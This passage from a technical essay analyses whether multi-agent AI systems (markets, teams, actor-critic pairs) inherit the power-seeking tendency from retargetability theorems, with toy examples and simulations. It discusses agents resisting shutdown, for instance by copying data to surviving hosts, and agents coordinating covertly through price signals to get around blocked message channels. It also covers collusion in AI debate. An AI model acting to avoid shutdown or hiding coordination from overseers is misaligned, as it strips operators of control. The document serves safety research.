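The mapping ω need not be defined for every intervention, and this matters for shutdown. A high-level model could predict the market's response to any change in demand but give no prediction for its response to an announced shutdown, because ω does not cover such announcements.

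Some games have several equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Each side of the equation is then a set of probability distributions, one for each equilibrium. Two agents with a shared payoff can therefore fail the test. An example in the paper's appendix has the same payoffs as the pair that both go right. If each agent responds as well as it can to the other's current policy, going left together and going right together are both equilibria of the low-level model. A single optimiser controlling both actions has only one solution, so it isn't a valid summary of the pair.

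If each agent instead picks the action that would be best once the other had responded to it, both go left, and the pair can be validly summarised as a single optimiser. So whether these two agents form a collective agent depends on how they reason as well as on what they want.

### When does the high-level agent count as an agent?

In this framework, a decision belongs to an agent with a given utility function if its policy maximises the expected value of that function whatever the other mechanisms are. Anything satisfies this definition if the utility function is constant. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that would also act differently, given the same observations, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

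This excludes the rock but not constant utility functions. A system that changed its policy with the phase of the moon, to no purpose, would be a non-trivial agent with constant utility. The definition requires behaviour to change and to be optimal for some utility function, but it doesn't require the changes to serve a goal.

A similar gap affects the intervention mapping, on which they deliberately place few restrictions because they think any further ones should depend on the application. For the committee of three that switches the system off unless its members agree, ω could translate each set of members' rankings into a ranking with the committee's actual choice at the top. An optimiser with that ranking would always choose what the committee chooses, so the committee qualifies as a collective agent, although it rarely keeps the system on.

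Power-seeking is an application that calls for a further restriction, and it is easy to derive. Let θ be the list of the members' utility functions, and assume that each list leads to a single probability distribution over outcomes. If the high-level agent is an optimiser, the group with utilities θ chooses as an optimiser with reward function ω(θ) would. Suppose also that permuting first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating first and permuting afterwards:

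ω(φ·θ) = φ·ω(θ)

for each permutation φ used in the counting argument. If the members could actually have the permuted utilities, theorem 3.6 carries over to the group:

1. Suppose the group favours A, the smaller set of outcomes, at θ. Then the optimiser favours A at ω(θ).
2. Since the optimiser is retargetable, it favours the larger set B at φ₁·ω(θ), φ₂·ω(θ) and so on up to φₙ·ω(θ).
3. These are the same reward functions as ω(φ₁·θ) to ω(φₙ·θ), so the group favours B at φ₁·θ to φₙ·θ.
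4. No two of the permutations can produce the same list of utilities, even from different starting lists. If they did, ω would translate the two results into the same reward function, and the optimiser satisfies a condition that forbids this.

The group therefore has the n-to-1 tendency, with the same n as the optimiser.

A group that maximises the sum of its members' utilities meets the extra condition if we permute everyone's utilities in the same way, because summing permuted utilities gives the same result as permuting their sum. The committee fails the condition because it treats "off" as a default, and so lacks the symmetry between outcomes that voting theorists call neutrality. When its members disagree, swapping "off" and "A" in all their rankings leaves "off" at the top of the translated ranking, whereas swapping the two in ω(θ) would put "A" there.

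This derivation shows what an exact transfer requires, at least in one form. It doesn't show that any real group meets the requirement, and real groups would probably meet it only approximately.

### An actor and a critic

One small system does behave like one agent. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. Neither is trained to maximise the reward itself.

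In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the actor makes a single choice between two actions. The action leads to state 0 or state 1, and the state determines the chance of a reward. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the chance of a reward is 0.3 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts

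- for action 0: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40
- for action 1: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75

The actor chooses action 1, as an agent maximising reward would. If we swap the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.70 and 0.35, and the actor switches to action 0. The pair responds to the new reward function as an optimiser would.

Applying the standard graphical method for finding an agent's incentives to the actor or the critic alone suggests that it has no incentive to influence the state. Changing where the actions lead has no effect on the actor as long as the critic's predictions stay the same, and the critic responds to such a change only by correcting its predictions. Kenton and colleagues argue that this is the wrong conclusion about the system and suggest modelling the pair as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a valid summary of the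 pair for any transition probabilities and any rewards in their setting.

The proof makes this a rare case in which we can carry out the whole transfer argument. The targeting parameter is the reward function, which is not the objective of either part. Because ω leaves it unchanged, we can permute and translate in either order. If the actor has three actions that lead with certainty to "off", A and B respectively, and we assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible arrangement, the pair switches itself off in two of the six cases, just like Pac-Man.

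It is also a very favourable case for treating a group as one agent, because engineers designed the two parts to maximise reward together and the critic in this model is never wrong. A group of agents assembled for other reasons isn't guaranteed to have either property. But the example shows that a company could inspect every agent in its market, find none with any interest in keeping the market on, and still be wrong to conclude that the market as a whole won't act to stay on.

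### Members that never adapt

It would be useful to have results that work in the other direction and rule out collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first one, which they number proposition 16. It has three conditions:

1. The high-level model is a *strong* abstraction of the low-level one, meaning that every setting of a high-level mechanism corresponds to some low-level intervention.
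2. The value mapping does not merge different observations. If the members can tell two situations apart, so can the high-level agent.
3. The members' mechanisms are independent, meaning that each member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

If all three conditions hold, the high-level decision is not a non-trivial agent. By the first condition, each situation the high-level agent might face results from some low-level intervention. By the third, the members follow the same policies in all of these situations, so they act the same way given the same observations. The high-level model has to reproduce their behaviour, so the high-level agent also acts the same way in every situation.

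The condition about merging observations exists because a coarse summary can make fixed behaviour look adaptive. Suppose a search agent always raises its price when it has more than 1,000 orders, but the high-level model records only whether the day was "busy", meaning more than 500 orders. If the usual busy day grows from 600 orders to 1,200, the price on busy days goes up. This looks like a new pricing policy in the high-level model, although the agent's rule has not changed.

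Proposition 16 excludes less than one might hope, because a fixed policy can still respond to what an agent observes. If every agent in the market follows the rule "when a shutdown notice arrives, copy your data to another host", the market may survive although none of its members ever changes its policy. A group also doesn't need to be an agent to have the power-seeking tendency in the sense of theorem 3.6. If each member ignores everything and picks at random, the group may well end up in the larger set of outcomes most of the time, even though Proposition 16 would correctly classify it as not an agent.

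Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could provide assurance about AI debate, a safety method in which two systems argue against each other so that people can judge which is right. Debate stops being safe if the two debaters collude. But if we count the training process as part of the system, proposition 16 couldn't give that assurance for debaters that learn from each other during training, because their policies are then far from independent.

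### Voting on pollution

The paper also includes a simulation, which measures how well single-agent models predict the behaviour of large groups. There are five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes that benefit level off and eventually reverse, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen.

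In the high-level model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues reduce citizens' values of a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and test whether the high-level model predicts the new pollution levels. A neural network serves as ω, taking the changes to all 1,000 citizens as input and estimating each country's new appetite for pollution. The researchers train it on 1,000 sets of changes and test it on another 500.

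They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their utility functions, and payments give them an incentive to report honestly. The country then chooses the level of pollution that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the whole country. The baseline forecast ignores the changes and always predicts the original pollution levels, or their average under the random dictator rule.

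| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the high-level model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is almost guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each individual function. A country that maximises this sum therefore fits the high-level model exactly, and the remaining error comes from estimating the model's parameters. Median voting is more interesting because the rule does not guarantee that the country maximises a function of this form.

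Even so, the good score is weaker evidence of collective agency than it looks. In the high-level model, country c pollutes by

q = α/2 − δ·Q,

where α measures its appetite for pollution and δ its aversion to the world total. Pick any five pollution levels and any values of δ. If we set α = 2(q + δ·Q) for each country, those five levels are an equilibrium of the high-level model. The form of the utility function therefore rules out no outcome at all, and the network can choose a new α for each country after every change. The low error under median voting shows that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in a regular way that a network can learn, which would also be true of many groups that are not agents.

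The random dictator's bad score has the opposite problem. After the draw, each country does exactly what one citizen wants, and it is hard to imagine a group that behaves more like a single agent. The model predicts badly because its prediction can't depend on which citizen was drawn. Its large error probably reflects the lottery, and is little evidence of whether the country pursues an objective on any given occasion.

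The simulation doesn't test power-seeking, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim it does. Each country chooses a number once, so it has no future options to protect and can't be shut down. The changes in preferences are also much milder than the theorems require. Values of a start between 0.35 and 0.65, and the interventions lower them by at most 0.1. Permuting a citizen's utilities over pollution levels would be far more drastic and would usually produce a utility function that the model can't represent.

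A group made up of well-organised groups is not necessarily well organised itself. Under VCG, each country behaves exactly like a single agent, but the five countries together do not maximise the world's total utility. Each one counts the harm its pollution does to its own citizens and ignores the harm to everyone else, so together they pollute too much.

### Does a collective agent need beliefs and goals?

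The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of a group agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out List's version of the definition, which builds on their joint work. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. A company might qualify if its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its adopted strategy sets its aims, and its managers act on both the information and the aims. Tomašev and colleagues mean this when they write about group agents.

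The transfer argument doesn't require a group to meet List and Pettit's account of agency. Theorem 3.6 concerns only how choices change with a targeting parameter, so a group could satisfy its conditions without representing anything. Conversely, a company can have forecasts and a strategy but still let one department block every decision, so it may be as hard to retarget as the committee. A group could therefore count as one agent on List and Pettit's account but not on the behavioural one, or the reverse, and the behavioural account is the relevant test for power-seeking.

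The weakness of this test is that somebody has to run it. The company can't repeatedly threaten to switch off its market, under every rearrangement of the members' goals, to see what happens. But it can read the messages between the agents. If several of them keep a shared forecast of when the servers will go down and a plan for that day, the company has reason to expect resistance before running any experiments. That is a practical reason to agree with *Explaining collective agency*, which argues against treating organised groups as black boxes whose inner workings an interpreter can ignore.

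## How much error the theorems tolerate

A real group is unlikely to match an optimiser exactly, so in step 3 of the transfer argument we have to establish how much a group can differ from one and still tend to seek power. This depends on how we measure the difference, and on whether the group's errors tend towards staying on or switching off.

### Errors in what the group chooses

As before, let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger one. For a given list of members' utilities, let p(A) and p(B) be the probabilities that the optimiser picks an outcome in each set, and let q(A) and q(B) be the group's probabilities. The optimiser acts on the translated reward function from the previous section, and the condition that permuting and translating can be done in either order still applies. Suppose p and q differ by at most e on each set. Then

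q(B) − q(A) ≥ [p(B) − e] − [p(A) + e] = p(B) − p(A) − 2e.

If the optimiser favours B by more than 2e, the group also favours B, and the same holds for A. An optimiser that never faces a tie picks its favourite outcome with certainty, so it always favours one set by exactly 1. If e is below 1/2, the group therefore favours the same set as the optimiser for every arrangement in the orbit, and it has the same n-to-1 tendency.

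The count depends only on which set the group favours, not on how strongly, so a group with an error of almost 1/2 can keep the same count as the optimiser and still survive much less often. In the Pac-Man example with e = 0.49, the group could survive with a probability of 51% under the four arrangements that favour survival, and never under the other two. The count would still be 4 to 2, but averaged over all six arrangements, the group would survive 34% of the time, compared with 67% for the optimiser.

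The opposite can happen when there are ties. Suppose two outcomes are worth 10 and the third is worth 0. The ghost is tied for best in two of the three possible arrangements of these values. An optimiser that breaks ties with a fair coin favours survival under one arrangement and the ghost under none. If the coin picks the ghost 50.1% of the time, the optimiser favours the ghost under two arrangements and survival under one, although the average probability of survival has barely changed. An error of e changes that average by at most e, so the average is a better guide than the count of arrangements to what a slightly faulty group will do.

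A group may also resemble a noisy optimiser, in which case the theorems tolerate less error. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, such an agent picks the best outcome 99.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10, it survives only 69% of the time when the ghost is worth 5. If a group imitates the agent at a temperature of 10, the 4-to-2 count is guaranteed to hold only if e is below about 0.19.

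### Small errors that add up

All of this assumes that e measures the error in where the group ends up, which can be much larger than the error in a single step. Suppose the market does what the optimiser would do, except that at each step there is a 0.1% chance that a fault permanently switches everything off. The chance that the market is still on after 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the optimiser would certainly still be on, an error of 0.001 per step has produced an e of about 0.63, which is more than the theorems tolerate.

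The shutdown theorem is hard to apply when faults can occur, because it is about perfectly patient agents, which care only about the very long run. With any fixed chance of a fatal fault per step, the market is certain to end up off, whatever its members want. But a market that will break down by accident in a few years could still resist a deliberate shutdown today. To say anything useful about such a market, we need to choose a period and measure e over it.

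### Goals for which the match fails

The group might match the optimiser well under most arrangements of the goals and badly under a few. In Pac-Man, if the group goes to the ghost under one of the four arrangements where the optimiser would survive, it survives under three arrangements and dies under three. This still satisfies the weakest definition of "most", which requires only that survival be at least as common as death, but the 2-to-1 tendency is gone. With a second such failure, the group survives under two arrangements and dies under four, which doesn't satisfy even the weakest definition.

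More generally, suppose that the optimiser's count is exactly n to 1 and that a fraction f of the whole orbit moves from B to A. B still has at least as many arrangements as A if

f ≤ (n − 1) / (2(n + 1)).

This allows no failures for n = 1, but it allows failure in one arrangement in six for n = 2, in 40% of arrangements for n = 9, and in 49.9% for n = 999. The tendency is therefore hard to reverse when there are far more ways to stay on than to be off.

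A much smaller error is enough to weaken the result. With n = 999, the optimiser favours A in 0.1% of arrangements. If the group fails to match the optimiser in another 1%, the ratio drops from 999 to 1 to about 90 to 1. This matters if some goals are likelier than others. If no arrangement is more than ten times as likely as it would be under equal weights, the optimiser favours A with probability at most 1%, as an earlier section showed. For the group, the same calculation gives a limit of 11%.

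### Why doing nearly as well is not enough

Results about groups often show only that a group does nearly as well as an optimiser by some measure of value. This is weaker than showing that the group makes the same choices, because two outcomes can be almost equally good even though the system is on in one and off in the other.

Suppose the three Pac-Man outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0, and we know only that the group always gets at least three-quarters of the best possible value. It can then pick any outcome worth at least 7.5. One such group goes to the ghost whenever that outcome is worth enough, and otherwise picks the best outcome. Another picks each acceptable outcome with equal probability.

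| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Group with a bias | Group that picks evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | Ghost | Ghost or cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | Ghost | Ghost or apple |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | Ghost | Ghost or cherry |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | Ghost | Ghost or apple |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Cherry | Cherry or apple |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | Apple | Cherry or apple |

The biased group dies under four of the six arrangements, while the optimiser dies under only two. The even-handed group favours survival under two arrangements, is evenly split under four, and never favours the ghost, so it has the power-seeking tendency. Yet the biased group has a higher average value, 9.3 compared with 9. A higher score therefore doesn't even make a group more likely to share the optimiser's tendency.

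The number of good-enough outcomes limits how much damage a bias can do. If there is only one way to be off, a group biased towards it will switch off whenever "off" is good enough. The share of arrangements of values in which this happens equals the share of outcomes that are good enough. For example, there might be 999 ways to stay on and one way to be off, worth 1 to 1,000 in some order. If an outcome must be worth at least 750 to be good enough, the group switches off under 25.1% of arrangements, so the tendency to stay on shrinks from 999:1 to about 3:1. If 600 of the 1,000 outcomes are good enough, the group switches off under 60% of arrangements, and the tendency is reversed.

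Habit could produce a bias like this. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser, starts with a base distribution of how often each option would normally occur. It ranks the options by utility and draws from the top part of that distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilisers have the power-seeking tendency if the base distribution is uniform. They conjecture that the tendency also holds whenever every outcome in B is at least as common in the base distribution as every outcome in A.

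Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose the ghost has a base probability of 60% and each fruit has 20%, and the quantiliser draws from the top half. If the ghost is the second-best outcome, the best fruit fills the first 20 percentage points and the ghost fills the other 30, so the quantiliser picks the ghost 60% of the time. It favours the ghost under four of the six arrangements. If shutting down when in doubt were normal practice in the market, and its agents improved on that practice only a little, the market might favour shutting down too.

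### When a guarantee about value does help

A guarantee about value tells us what the group will choose if the alternative is bad enough. Suppose the group's average value is within L of the best possible, and the best outcome in A is worse than the best outcome overall by g. Each time the group ends up in A it loses at least g, so

q(A) ≤ L/g.

If A and B cover all the outcomes, the group favours B whenever g is more than 2L. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a guaranteed average of 8, L is 2. If the ghost is worth 5, g is 5 and the group picks the ghost at most 40% of the time. With utilities of 10, 8 and 0 and a ghost worth 8, g is only 2, and the group could pick the ghost every time and still meet the same guarantee.

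The same kind of margin helps when the larger set of options contains only an approximate copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues require an exact copy and leave "almost similar" sets to future work. Suppose that each option in A has a counterpart in B whose value, once we swap the rewards, differs from the original's by at most δ. Compared with an exact copy, the swap can then raise the best value in A by at most δ and lower the best value in B by at most δ. It still turns every goal that favours A by more than 2δ into one that favours B, so the count can miss only goals that favour A by 2δ or less.

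Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown still does so after its environment changes slightly. They assume that every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". A policy plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles being off but that it can leave. Even an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the policy may then never shut down.

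The theorem is about a single agent, but it doesn't depend on how the policy is produced. If a group's joint policy were within ε/2 of optimal for a known objective, and the other conditions held, the group would shut down too. Knowing that the policy's value is near-optimal is enough here because the premise covers all near-optimal policies, including those with a bias towards staying on. To show in the same way that a group will stay on, we would need to know that every near-optimal policy stays on, which the power-seeking theorems don't show. Turner and Tadepalli's version covers many procedures that aren't optimal, but it counts what one given procedure chooses under each goal, and another near-optimal procedure may choose differently.

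### The price of anarchy

The best-known guarantee about the value self-interested agents achieve is the price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve.

Suppose many agents each have a small job to run on one of two hosts. The first host always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of all jobs sent to it. Because x is at most 1, the second host is never slower, so in equilibrium every agent uses it and every job takes an hour. A planner would send half the jobs to each host. Half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network where delays rise linearly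 with traffic and each agent's share of the traffic is negligible.

This is a strong result about uncoordinated groups, since it shows that the agents do nearly as well as a centralised optimiser. It does not establish step 2 of the transfer argument, because it limits only how far the group's outcome can fall short of the best one, and a bias in which of the remaining outcomes the group chooses can still reverse the tendency. If three outcomes have costs 3, 4 and 9, a group whose costs are within 4/3 of the minimum can choose either of the first two, and may therefore choose the ghost under four of the six arrangements.

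Even in the example with two hosts, the agents' behaviour differs visibly from the planner's. The agents abandon the first host, and if its owner closes it for lack of business, the market loses its fallback. The planner would have kept both hosts in use, but only to avoid congestion, not to keep options open.

Rearranging the goals can also take a game outside the scope of Roughgarden and Tardos's bound. In the example, the average time is 1 − x + x² hours, which is lowest when x is 1/2 and rises smoothly on either side. If we swap the values of "half the jobs on each host" and "all the jobs on the second host", the average time jumps up at x = 1/2 and drops at x = 1. No pair of hosts with linear delays has an average time that jumps like this, so the bound doesn't apply after the swap. The power-seeking theorems compare a decision-maker's behaviour across such swaps, so we would need a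 bound that covers all the rearranged games too.

The price of anarchy can still rule out shutdown in particular cases. If the cost of being off is more than 4/3 of the minimum, no equilibrium in a game that meets the bound can leave the market off. But we would have to know this about the market's actual goal, and the theorems were supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

### Does the tendency appear before learning has finished?

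Many procedures match an optimiser only in the limit of unlimited learning time. Suppose a sequence of procedures p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on converges to a procedure p that has the n-to-1 tendency. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, "under rather mild conditions" which they don't specify, there is a time T after which every procedure in the sequence has the tendency too.

For a single orbit without ties, the conjecture is easy to prove if the limit is an optimiser. The orbit contains finitely many arrangements, and for each one e eventually falls below 1/2 and stays there, so we can take T to be the latest of these times. The full conjecture is harder because the tendency has to hold in every orbit at once, and T may differ between orbits.

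Turner and Tadepalli's own example shows how this can go wrong. Value iteration is a standard algorithm that starts with a guess at the value of each state. In each sweep, it replaces the guess with the state's reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. Suppose Pac-Man's three outcomes pay a reward of r at every step for ever, with a discount rate of 0.9. After t sweeps, the estimated value of an outcome is

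10r(1 − 0.9ᵗ) + 0.9ᵗ × the initial guess.

Suppose the initial guess is 10 for the ghost and 0 for the two fruits. After 50 sweeps, the ghost's advantage from this guess has shrunk to about 0.05, but the algorithm still chooses the ghost whenever its reward is within about 0.005 of the best. If the rewards are 10, 9.996 and 0, it goes to the ghost under four of the six arrangements. Another 50 sweeps would correct this, but the same error would then occur with rewards that are even closer together. No number of sweeps is enough for every goal, even though the algorithm converges to an optimal policy for each one.

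We can avoid the problem by excluding near-ties. If any two outcomes differ in reward by at least some fixed amount, the head start eventually becomes too small to matter for any goal. Turner and Tadepalli prove a finite-time result for another case, in which near-ties do no harm. A learner repeatedly chooses among five actions, usually picking the one that looks best but exploring a different one with probability ε. Each action always gives the same reward, so a single try reveals its exact value. After T trials, the learner settles on the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ, however small its advantage over the others. If ε is 0.1, this probability exceeds 1/2 after 28 trials. Payoffs in a real market are noisy, so the closer two options are, the more trials it takes to tell them apart.

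Errors that favour no particular outcome are also harmless. If value iteration draws its initial guesses for the three outcomes independently from the same distribution, the ghost is no more likely to start with the highest value than either fruit. Averaged over the guesses, the procedure treats all three outcomes alike, so it has the 2-to-1 tendency from the first sweep, even though its choices may still be poor. A later section covers rules that treat outcomes alike in this way. Agents built from a model that has learnt to comply with shutdown requests would start with an error that favours compliance, which the company hosting them would want.

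The conjecture can fail even in a single orbit if there are ties in the limit. Suppose a group behaves like the satisficer from an earlier section, which accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and so is evenly split under four of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. Suppose also that at time t the group has a probability of 1/t of going to the ghost by mistake. This breaks all four ties in the ghost's favour. For every t above 2, the group therefore favours the ghost under four arrangements and disfavours it under two, although in the limit it never favours the ghost.

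These examples show that the conjecture's conditions must rule out lopsided errors or keep the goals away from ties. They don't refute the conjecture, because its "rather mild conditions" could be read as excluding them. Two searches of arXiv found no later proof or refutation, but neither covered the online forums.

A weaker version needs no such conditions. For a fixed probability distribution over goals, the group's average probability of staying on converges as long as the group converges for each goal separately. In the value iteration example, if we draw the three rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best two are within 0.005 of each other only about 1.5% of the time, so after 50 sweeps the head start has almost no effect on the average. The group must still converge to something like an optimiser, and agents that learn from one another don't always converge.

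## Teams that share one objective but not their information

The transfer argument is most likely to work for a team, meaning a collective whose members all have the same reward function. A team already has the single objective that step 2 requires. It still differs from a centralised optimiser because each member acts only on its own observations.

### A coordinator that nobody has to build

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a theoretical way around this difference. The agents in its model keep some observations private and post others to a memory that all of them can read. The paper adds a fictitious coordinator who sees only the shared memory. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action, because the right action may depend on something only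 that agent has seen. In the market, the shared memory might be a public order book, and a prescription might be "refuse new orders if your own queue is longer than 50".

They illustrate this with two agents and signals that are either 0 or 1. Both agents see a common signal, each also sees a private one, and each then picks one of two actions. A strategy names an action for each of the four combinations of signals an agent can see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of strategies. A brute-force search compares all 256 pairs.

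The coordinator waits for the common signal. Each agent then needs a rule for only two cases, and there are four such rules, which makes 16 pairs of prescriptions. The coordinator compares 16 pairs in case the common signal is 0 and another 16 in case it is 1, or 32 in total. It can deal with the two cases separately because the expected cost is

P(signal is 0) × (cost if it is 0) + P(signal is 1) × (cost if it is 1),

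and the prescriptions for one case affect only one of these terms.

This shortcut doesn't discard any strategies. Any of the 16 pairs for one case can go with any of the 16 for the other, which gives the original 256. Fixing the common signal in a strategy gives a prescription, and combining the prescriptions for both signals gives the strategy back. The agents take the same actions either way, so the shared objective has the same value and the two problems are equivalent. For longer problems, the proof must also allow the coordinator's prescriptions to depend on its earlier ones. The agents can reconstruct those earlier prescriptions because nothing is ever lost from the shared memory.

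The agents do not need an actual coordinator. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) gives an algorithm in which each agent solves the coordinator's problem itself by simulating possible futures. The agents use the same random number generator, so their simulations are identical and they reach matching prescriptions without sending each other messages. The paper proves that the result converges to the best joint strategy. Copies of one AI model could presumably do something similar if they had a shared random seed and a good enough simulator of their environment.

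### What an optimal team inherits

If the team finds its best joint strategy, it behaves exactly like the coordinator. Both have the same reward function, so permuting the rewards before translating from one to the other gives the same result as permuting them afterwards, and the exact transfer derived earlier holds. However, the original power-seeking theorems do not cover the coordinator, because they assume finitely many states and an agent that knows which one it is in. The coordinator knows neither the state of the world nor what the agents privately remember, so it has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over both.

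There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and we can't treat each one as a state and permute the rewards among them. A belief's reward is the average of the underlying states' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so most such permutations would produce rewards that no team could have. If the agents' private memories can grow without limit, the coordinator's problem is also one of the infinite, partly observable problems that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* leaves open.

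We can avoid beliefs altogether, however, if the team has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, actions and observations. The team then has finitely many deterministic joint strategies, and randomising can't beat the best of them. Each joint strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes, and an optimal team picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli's result for choices based on expected utility could then apply to the team, if its conditions hold. One condition is that the swaps leave the set of available lotteries unchanged.

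Everything then depends on which lotteries the team can bring about, and private information can remove some of them.

### An option that private information removes

Suppose the company will close one of two hosts, east or west, at midnight, with equal probability. One agent learns which host will close. A second agent holds the market's data and can copy it to only one host. If the second agent picks the surviving host, the market stays on and the first agent decides whether the market does A or B. Otherwise the market turns off.

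A controller that knew everything both agents know could bring about "off", A or B with certainty. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and the controller would switch the market off under two of them, as in the Pac-Man example.

If the agents can't communicate, the second agent has to guess. The team can still guarantee "off", because the second agent can decline to copy anything. But the team can achieve at best a 50% chance of A, with a 50% chance of "off", and the same goes for B. Turner and Tadepalli's condition fails because swapping "off" with A turns the guarantee of "off" into a guarantee of A, which the team no longer has.

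The team still tries to stay on whenever A or B is worth more than "off", which is the case in four of the six arrangements, and it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all six, the market stays on 33% of the time, compared with 67% under the informed controller. If there were ten hosts and only one survived, the average would be under 7%, and the market would be more likely to go off than to stay on under every arrangement.

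This team wants to stay on as often as the informed controller does, but a theorem about outcomes would not show this. The company should be interested in both what the team wants and what it achieves, since a team that keeps trying may eventually find a way to share the missing information.

Zhang and colleagues point out that agents who never communicate explicitly can still inform one another by changing something in the environment that others observe. The first agent could set an odd price if the east host is going to close and an even price otherwise. If the second agent sees the price in time, the team regains its certain options. An optimal set of prescriptions will include such a code if one is available and worth using, so the company can't be sure an option is closed just because it has blocked the agents' message channel.

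The timing of shared information also matters. Nayyar and colleagues' model includes teams whose members see one another's observations only after a fixed delay, or at regular intervals. If the delay is an hour and one agent hears of the closure 30 minutes beforehand, its teammates will learn of it too late, but with two hours' notice the team would have every option that the informed controller has.

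### Improving one agent at a time

All of this assumes that the team finds its best joint strategy. The coordinator compares whole sets of prescriptions, whereas agents that learn separately usually improve their own behaviour while the others' stays roughly fixed. They may stop at a *person-by-person optimum*, where no agent can raise the shared reward by changing its own strategy alone. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) warn in *Decentralized stochastic control* that such an optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint strategy. The pair from the first section that keeps going right for a reward of 1 is at such a point, and would stay there even if the reward for both going left rose from 2 to a million.

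To see what this does to the power-seeking tendency, suppose that a market does A if two agents both choose A, does B if both choose B, and otherwise goes off. Assume that an agent changes its choice only if doing so increases the reward. If both agents start by choosing to stop, neither can change the outcome alone, so the market is off under all six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. If both start with A, either can switch the market off, but neither can bring about B. They end up off under three arrangements:

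- the two in which "off" is worth most
- the one in which B is worth 10, "off" 5 and A 0.

The coordinator would be off under only the first two of these. Its 2-to-1 tendency becomes 1 to 1 in a team that starts with A, and disappears in a team that is off at the start.

We can express the same difference with Turner and colleagues' version of POWER for non-optimal agents. If we draw the three rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and count only long-run reward, the team that starts off has a POWER of 1/2, the team that starts with A has 2/3, and the coordinator has 3/4. The team would gain power by coordinating better, even without new resources.

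Getting stuck can also keep the market on. Suppose instead that the market keeps doing A unless both agents stop. If both are running, neither can switch it off alone, so neither has a reason to stop. The market then stays on under all six arrangements, including the three in which "off" is worth more than A and a coordinator would have switched it off. This is worse for the company than facing an optimiser, because the market stays on even if the company gives every agent a reward function that favours shutdown.

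Whether a team of separate learners is easier to switch off than a single optimiser depends on where the team starts and which outcome needs coordination. Nayyar and colleagues note that under certain conditions every person-by-person optimum is also a global one, but in general the equivalence with a coordinator does not cover teams that stop at a person-by-person optimum. Mahajan and Mannan also state that the coordinator approach requires someone to choose all the strategies together before the system starts. A developer who trains a whole team jointly might come close to this, but agents from different suppliers in an open market probably would not.

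### How hard is the joint plan to find?

Even a developer who plans for the whole team may not find the best strategy. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares the difficulty of planning for one agent and for several, over a limited number of steps. If a single agent always knows the state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If a single agent sees only part of the state, exact methods take exponential time. For two or more agents with different partial observations, the paper proves that no polynomial-time method exists, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 20, exponential growth gives 2²⁰, which is about a million, while doubly exponential growth gives 2 to the power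 of 2²⁰, which has more than 300,000 digits.

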